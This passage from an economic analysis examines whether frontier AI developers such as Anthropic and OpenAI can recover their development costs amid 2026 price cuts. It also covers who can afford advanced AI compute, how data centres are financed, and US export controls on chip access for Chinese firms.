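
A developer can earn back what it spends if its models sell well enough before better ones replace them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic came close to covering all its costs, including research, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Both companies were cutting prices, and if prices fall to the cost of serving customers, nothing is left to pay for development.

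### Why competition threatens the fixed cost

Suppose two companies each spend $5 billion developing equally good models, and serving a customer costs either of them $10 a month. At a price of $20 a month, each earns $10 per customer toward recovering the $5 billion. But if one company charges $19, it can win most of the other's customers, so the other charges $18. Because the $5 billion is already spent whatever they charge, each company gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $10, where neither recovers any of its development spending.

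In Bertrand competition, companies selling interchangeable products undercut each other until their prices only just cover their running costs. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described the market for language models as close to this in November 2024, when many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered those costs. A company can still charge more if its model is better than its rivals' or if customers find it hard to leave.

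The revenue a developer needs depends on its gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers:

**revenue needed = development cost ÷ gross margin**

To earn back $5 billion in development costs at a 50% margin, a developer needs $10 billion of revenue from the model before a better one replaces it. That requires sales of $10 billion a year if the replacement arrives after twelve months, or a rate of $20 billion a year if it arrives after six.

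| Gross margin | Revenue needed | Yearly rate, 12-month life | Yearly rate, 6-month life | Yearly rate, 4-month life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $16.7 billion | $16.7 billion | $33 billion | $50 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 70% | $7.1 billion | $7.1 billion | $14 billion | $21 billion |

A price cut reduces profit per unit by a larger percentage than it reduces the price. If a developer with a 50% margin cuts its price by 20% and its running costs per unit stay the same, its margin falls to 37.5%, and it has to sell 67% more units to recover the same $5 billion.

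Sales don't usually stop on the day a rival releases something better. If profit declines gradually instead, halving at regular intervals, the total is:

**total profit = first month's profit × half-life in months ÷ ln 2**

In its note on Anthropic's filing, the investment research firm PitchBook puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at 6 to 12 months. If profits faded at the same rate, a model that cost $5 billion would initially have to earn between $290 million and $580 million a month, after serving costs, to recover its cost.

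### Whether GPT-5 repaid its research

Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both suggested that each model earns enough to pay for its own development, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested this for Epoch AI using press reports about OpenAI's finances. They counted everything OpenAI sold between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 in December, because OpenAI doesn't publish separate accounts for each model:

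| Item | Estimate for the four months |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve customers | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

OpenAI's revenue exceeded the cost of computing by about $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%. After other running costs, OpenAI about broke even, and it probably made a loss after giving Microsoft around 20% of its revenue under an agreement. The $2 billion gross profit was much less than the $5 billion spent on research. At the same monthly gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed to remain OpenAI's main model for ten months to recover that spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

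The $5 billion is the least certain part of the comparison. Some of that research will help with later models, so not all of the spending should count as a cost of GPT-5. But GPT-5 also drew on work from before those four months, including OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

Free users account for much of the low margin. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computing for paying customers and nearly as much on free users. If one treats the free service as advertising, the margin on that year's $13.1 billion of revenue was about 66%. The company still has to pay for the free service, but it could spend less on it or earn more from it. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

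Even if Amodei and Altman were right about individual models, a growing company could lose money every year. In this example, each model earns twice what it cost, and spending grows 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have:

| Year | Profit from last year's model | Spending on next year's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
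| 3 | $7 billion | $12.3 billion | −$5.3 billion |
| 4, if spending stops growing | $24.5 billion | $12.3 billion | +$12.3 billion |

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts this in terms of chips. With a 50% gross margin, a company that uses half its computing to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half, which it can use for research. But suppose its computing will triple by next year, with half still serving customers. To use as much for research now as it will use for customers then, it would need 1.5 times all the computing it has today.

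The last row of the table is the weak point, because a company that stops increasing its research budget makes a large profit only if its customers stay. If its rivals keep spending, it may lose those customers to their next models within months.

### The accounts for the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that Anthropic mainly blamed its expensive short-term computing contracts, and also cited the $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. If short-term computing cost 50% more than long-term, as in the earlier example, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion by paying the long-term price, and would have made an operating profit.

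The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of how the business is performing, because most of it came from a rise in the value of notes that Anthropic's investors can exchange for shares.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives comparable figures for OpenAI. Both companies' adjusted results leave out pay in company shares, and Anthropic's also leave out the donation charges:

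| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted margin in the second quarter | 19% | −150% |

OpenAI's pay in shares came to another $2.6 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. It lost $1.60 per dollar in 2025, according to audited figures in capefearadvisors, so its losses are growing more slowly than its sales.

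The revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts all sales cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but it can't explain the difference between a small loss and one of more than $10 billion.

Epoch AI's test can be roughly applied to Anthropic's accounts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports a gross margin of roughly 50%, based on figures Anthropic gave investors. At that margin, Anthropic's third-quarter gross profit, its sales minus the cost of serving customers, was $8.5 billion. Its second-quarter expenses were $10.6 billion, of which serving customers would have accounted for $5.8 billion. The third-quarter gross profit was about 1.8 times the remaining $4.8 billion, which paid for research and everything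 else.

The true margin may be higher. If Anthropic spent less than $3.3 billion on computing for customers in the third quarter, as estimated earlier, that was under a fifth of its revenue. With an 80% margin, gross profit would have covered the previous quarter's other spending about 1.6 times, so the conclusion hardly depends on the margin. Rapid growth helped, but Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit shows that its sales that quarter covered its research spending. This is better evidence that a frontier developer can recover its costs than anything in OpenAI's accounts, though a single profitable quarter is a short record.

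### The price war

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in the summer and autumn of 2026 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). On 30 July, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. The model was about a month old, so if the new price covers the cost of serving it, either the old price was at least five times that cost or the cost fell sharply in July.

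According to OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna would have been a worse deal than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the price cut. Stenlund (2026) writes in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, for the Swedish site Realtid, that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot had been winning business customers in the United States and Europe.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is better and costs a fifth less. In September, two companies released cheaper versions of their main models within hours of each other (Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*).

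The price cuts have cost Anthropic little so far. It told investors that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of the roughly $17.6 billion it would otherwise have earned. The $600 million may leave out revenue lost when customers switched to a cheaper model, from Anthropic or another company. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions (MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026)), so further cuts would affect most of its business.

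Dina cites a Bloomberg report that aggressive price cuts, along with new models and a bigger push into agents, helped OpenAI's revenue growth recover. This growth doesn't necessarily earn back development costs, because the extra customers pay less.

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares these prices to Amazon's early years, when low prices and free shipping attracted customers and profits came later. The same plan works for AI developers only if customers stay when prices stop falling, or if running costs keep falling after prices settle.

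### Falling token prices and rising rents

On 30 November 2026, Phillips argued in Axios that the AI industry was unlikely to make lasting profits any time soon, because falling token prices and rising chip rents that year had left its costs above what it could charge, by a growing margin.

The two prices don't determine the margin by themselves, because a chip can also produce more tokens than before. For a company that rents its chips:

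**gross margin = 1 − rent per hour ÷ (price per token × tokens per hour)**

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and produces a million tokens, which the company sells for $6. Its margin is 50%. Then the price of a million tokens falls to $3 and the rent rises to $4.50:

| Tokens per hour | Revenue per hour | Rent per hour | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $3 | $4.50 | −50% |
| 2 million | $6 | $4.50 | 25% |
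| 3 million | $9 | $4.50 | 50% |
| 4 million | $12 | $4.50 | 63% |

The company needs three times the output to keep its old margin. This large increase seems possible given the earlier estimate that better methods cut the cost of achieving a given test result to about a third each year. Rising rents raise costs only for companies that need new contracts, and many rents had started to fall by November.

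The accounts show some of the pressure Phillips describes. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term computing. But OpenAI's margin improved over the same period, so rising rents and falling prices did not push both companies further into loss.

Optimists cite the Jevons paradox against Phillips. He agrees that usage has surged as tokens have become cheaper, but replies that investors need customers to spend more, and that growth in spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of the work.

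Kharazian's evidence is worrying for developers because heavy users are the most likely to show where the market is going. The leaders' sales don't yet reflect it. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, an increase of 47%. Those figures stop in September, so they can't show whether spending slowed during the autumn. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of September. Its revenue for the whole quarter, multiplied by four, was $40 billion, so its sales were still rising as the quarter ended.

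### Whether the market will support only a few developers

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could, such as a city's water supply. Korinek and Vipra argue that AI has some of the same features. Every competing developer pays its own fixed cost, so one company with all the customers would have a lower average cost than five companies with a fifth each. The same model can also write software, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so a large developer spreads its costs over many uses.

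A simple formula gives the largest number of developers that can cover their costs:

**number of developers = market revenue × gross margin ÷ yearly development spending of each**

If customers spend $100 billion a year, the gross margin is 50% and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on development to keep up, the market can support five developers. If development spending then rises 3.5-fold, the market can still support five if it grows as much, but only two if it doubles. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether costs or revenue would grow faster.

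Over the past year, revenue has grown faster than spending on computing. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than five times what it was a year earlier, while their computing spending has been growing about fourfold and threefold a year, respectively. By this measure, the market had more room for competitors, at least those that could win customers. This would quickly reverse if customers' spending slowed while research budgets kept growing.

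Korinek and Vipra also consider whether the market could tip, meaning that one company gets so far ahead that most of the others give up. Many online platforms came to dominate their markets this way after years of losses. They benefited from network effects, because each new user made the service more useful to the others. A chatbot's users gain little from each other, though a developer can use their conversations to improve its next model. People also tend to stay with the product they know.

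Their other concern, which is specific to AI, is that if AI speeds up research, the laboratory with the best internal model could keep widening its lead. Anthropic appears to take this seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can improve themselves.

So far, customers have switched suppliers too readily for one company to dominate the market. At the end of 2023, about 69% of spending on generative AI went on OpenAI's models, including those sold through Microsoft, and Anthropic was too small to be listed separately in the same estimate. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue. In October, OpenAI was gaining ground again, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026).

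Customers may find it harder to switch developers over time. PitchBook argues that large customers build a developer's model into their own systems, and that the cost of changing those systems outlasts any lead on benchmarks. This could help Anthropic recover its costs from a model that is no longer the best. It would also make it harder for a new developer to win those customers with a better model.

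New developers have been more successful at building good models than at making money from them. In September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. クラウド Watch's *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Meta and SpaceXAI were also competing on token prices. But China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, even though the best Chinese models are only months behind.

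Concentrated revenue doesn't prove that competition has failed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a large market share may simply mean that a company is more efficient. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet charge what they like.

The evidence fits a market with a few large sellers that still compete hard on price. If losses forced some of them out, the rest could charge more. Open-weight models would limit the increase, because a leading developer can charge extra only for what its newer model does better than they do. That limit would weaken if the developers of open-weight models also ran out of money or stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

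## Who can afford to build advanced AI?

Thousands of organisations can afford to run or adapt an advanced model, and perhaps a few dozen could afford to build one some time after the leaders do. Only about five companies spend enough to compete to be the first to build the most capable model. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very few chips and rely on rented computing, some of it financed by investors through loans. Even a rich developer can fail for lack of chips, electricity or government permission, as Chinese companies found in November 2026.

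### What each budget buys

| Budget | What it buys | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Adapting an open-weight model, or running a copy | University groups, small companies |
| $10 million | One good training run, with little left for research | Start-ups, research institutes, most governments |
| $1 billion a year | Following the leaders some months behind | Chinese developers, the richest start-ups, larger governments |
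| Tens of billions a year | Competing to build the best model first | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX |

At the price and utilisation of the $800 million run, $100,000 buys about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is less than a third of what SmolLM3 took, so a university group with this budget can't pre-train even a good small model. It can do much more with a model that someone else has pre-trained. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on another billion tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which would cost about $300 at the same price and utilisation. The actual cost would be several times higher, because the chips have to hold all of the model's trillion weights and would work less efficiently. Most of the $100,000 would go on preparing examples, testing and failed attempts.

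Running an unmodified copy takes less skill, but it isn't always cheaper. Kimi K2.6 barely fits on three Blackwell chips, which cost between $53,000 and $263,000 a year at the hourly prices used earlier. An organisation that uses the model only occasionally would spend less by paying per token.

A budget of $10 million would cover a training run like Kimi K2.5's, but not the research that made the run succeed. If a start-up employs ten people at $330,000 each, it has $6.7 million left. Spending a third of that on the final run buys about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, seven times SmolLM3's total and less than half of DeepSeek-V3's. That could produce a good specialised model, such as one for speech or protein design. A start-up that wants a general model should probably adapt an open-weight one instead.

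A budget of $1 billion a year is well above what MiniMax or Z.ai was spending in 2025. A developer that divided this budget as Z.ai did would have about $590 million for research computing. It would spend between $70 million and $130 million of that on final training runs, based on the shares the two companies spent on theirs. GPT-5's final run would cost about $106 million at the same prices. The developer could therefore train a model of that size today, more than a year after OpenAI did, and better methods would probably make it a better model.

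The leaders spend far more than followers, with Anthropic's computing costing close to $40 billion a year by the autumn of 2026. Most of the extra money pays for serving customers and for experiments that followers can skip. Followers can also wait for costs to fall instead of paying today's prices to be first.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates how much computing the five leading developers were using in December 2025. It converts every kind of chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed:

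| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell which of the two had more. Only OpenAI has published its total power capacity over several years. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

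The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100s. By then, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, but not all were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were in use and the five had about half. Epoch AI concludes that their share was probably under half. The rest includes chips used by smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models, and chips used to choose advertisements, generate video and study biology.

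A company may own much more AI computing than it uses itself. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, but Google says roughly half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers.

### Why renting lets a company compete

Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI. Building that much at $38 billion per gigawatt would cost about $53 billion, nearly twelve times Anthropic's revenue that year. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025. Much of its hardware was Amazon's Trainium chips, which may cost less than the Nvidia servers in the $38 billion estimate, but Anthropic still could not have bought that much hardware from its own income.

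Renting chips spreads the cost over years and leaves construction to a company that already has land, power and good credit. A cloud company can take the risk more easily because it can rent them to someone else if one customer fails.

This arrangement can leave a developer dependent on a competitor for computing. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, although xAI builds rival models. Google also supplies Anthropic with chips while competing with it. When a contract ends, either company could decide that its own laboratory needs the computing more.

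### How Anthropic finances its computing

A developer that rents computing still has to commit to payments years ahead. In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

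Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses their cloud capacity, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If its sales stopped growing, the next year's commitments would take all of its revenue.

Anthropic's customers have promised it much less in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to a multi-year minimum.

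Lenders have nevertheless been willing to pay for its hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which works as follows:

1. Anthropic promises to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company created for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors in stages, as the equipment arrives.
3. That company buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic.
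4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, can take over the lease or have the systems sold. It then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Broadcom's guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. Investors lent $24 billion with the guarantee at 5.75% interest, but wanted 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without it. Paying the higher rate on the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year at first. The guarantee accounts for only part of that saving, because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first.

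Anthropic also needs buildings for these systems. Separate companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. A firm called Fluidstack will rent the sites and provide the capacity to Anthropic, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Broadcom and Google take these risks because they benefit when more TPUs are sold. But if demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying just as used chips lost most of their value. The guarantees would then require Broadcom to cover a larger loss while its own sales were falling.

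### Whether finance will limit growth

Large cloud companies pay for much of the world's AI computing, and their spending has caught up with their income. The table gives capital spending from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, and free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026):

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
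|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The companies calculate these figures in slightly different ways, and Google's cash flow reflects a European fine and a stock of TPUs for sale. Even so, the four together paid out about $26 billion more than they took in. Epoch AI predicted in June that capital spending at these companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations around the third quarter. The spending was growing by 70% a year and the cash by only 23%.

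If the two amounts are equal now and keep growing at those rates, the companies will need other sources of money for 28% of their capital spending a year from now and 48% in two years. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, so the gap could be around $280 billion. They have already started to raise outside money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold $85 billion of shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Investors are also getting nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled, as Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

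The argument that finance won't be the limit rests partly on accounting. These companies pay for a server upfront but spread its cost over several years when calculating profit, so all of them are still profitable. Microsoft says demand for its cloud service exceeds supply. Epoch AI also points out that Anthropic's backers raised nearly $50 billion for a programme it announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same kind of deal for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. That would take roughly $700 billion of lending for the chips alone, at the price of the first deal.

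Anthropic's case is unusually favourable because its revenue rose more than fivefold within months of the announcement. A developer that grew more slowly would probably pay more interest or need a larger guarantee. A shortage of finance is unlikely to stop growth in 2027, since lenders and buyers have already committed so much. Several more years of 70% growth would be much harder to pay for unless AI revenue grows nearly as fast. S&P, the credit-rating company, expects the largest cloud companies' cash flow to stay negative through 2027 and recover only by 2029.

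### Chips, power and permission

Microsoft had the money for its planned 2026 spending but cut the plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

Electricity causes similar delays. Its price matters little to an AI developer, but arranging a site with permits and a large power connection may take years. This is partly why Anthropic's five sites belong to several companies. Each company already had some of what was needed, and they can all build at the same time.

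Chinese companies have a harder problem because the United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. They had been getting round the ban by renting such chips in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a $2.5 billion deal of this kind that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged in Malaysia. American export law covered shipping a chip but not using one over the internet, as one congressman complained in Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

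A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American.

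"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. One unit is a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

**H100: 989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 units**

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, at one data centre or several linked ones. This matches the law firm Perkins Coie's conversion for an earlier rule, in which 790 million units equalled roughly 50,000 high-end chips. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than eight months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. A company with that much computing power could follow the leaders slowly, but it would have almost none left for experiments.

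### What the controls cost Chinese developers

The effects appeared within weeks. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next main model. Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, came out about two months behind the best commercial models. A six-month delay would have put it about eight months behind, and the company would have had to pay its staff for those extra months without a new product to sell.

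Money is not the main problem for the largest Chinese companies. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, up 60% in a year. At that rate, Alibaba would spend about $30 billion a year, though this figure covers the whole company. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers.

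ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives an idea of what this switch costs. It compares 400-megawatt data centres over three years, using the speed that the chips' memory would allow in training. Adding up its figures for construction, hardware, electricity and staff gives these totals:

| | US, Nvidia GB200 | China, Huawei chips | China, Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
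| Total cost | $10.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Usable speed, in 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Cost per 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | $42,000 | $54,000 | $73,000 |

Computing on Huawei's chips costs about 30% more than in the American data centre, even though construction, electricity and labour are all cheaper in China. ChinaTalk concludes that with H200s, China could get about as much computing per dollar as the United States, but ChinaTalk's own prices imply that China would pay about 75% more for the same computing. The H200's main advantage is that a Chinese data centre could do nearly twice as much computing with the same power. These results depend heavily on hardware prices, which few buyers disclose. The American total of about $24 billion per gigawatt to build and equip a data centre also looks low, since Epoch AI's figure is $38 billion.

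A shortage of chips handicaps Chinese companies more than the 30% higher price, which would be a modest problem on its own. Huawei depends on a shrinking stock of foreign memory, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some of their orders. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres.

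The controls could eventually help China's chip industry by sending it billions of dollars in orders. But for the next year or two, Chinese developers will probably have less computing power than they planned, however much they are willing to pay.

### Public computers

Governments also pay for AI computing, mainly so that universities and small companies can do research, but they spend a tiny fraction of what a leading developer does. In 2023, an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026.

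The next table compares three programmes with the 1.74 million H100s that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The German and British machines use Nvidia's GH200, which contains a GPU much like the H100. India's programme uses a mix of chips, so its share is approximate.

| Programme | Number of chips | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | About 24,000 | 1.4% |
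| Isambard-AI, in Britain | About 5,400 | 0.3% |
| IndiaAI Mission, as of 2025 | About 38,000 | About 2% |

These machines are still large enough to build a model that trails the leading ones. At 35% utilisation, all of JUPITER could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about eight days, and Isambard-AI could do it in five weeks. But many scientific projects share each machine, and a model also needs experiments, data and a full-time team. A government that wanted its own model would have to give one group a large part of the machine for months and pay salaries that compete with industry's.

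These machines don't have enough computing power to train the first advanced AI. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would occupy all of JUPITER for nearly two years. In 2025 the European Union announced plans for up to five larger sites, called "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as fast as 2.5 H100s, one site could finish that run in a little over two months. But compute for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year, so if a site takes two years to build, the leaders' runs could be 25 times as large when it opens as when construction began.
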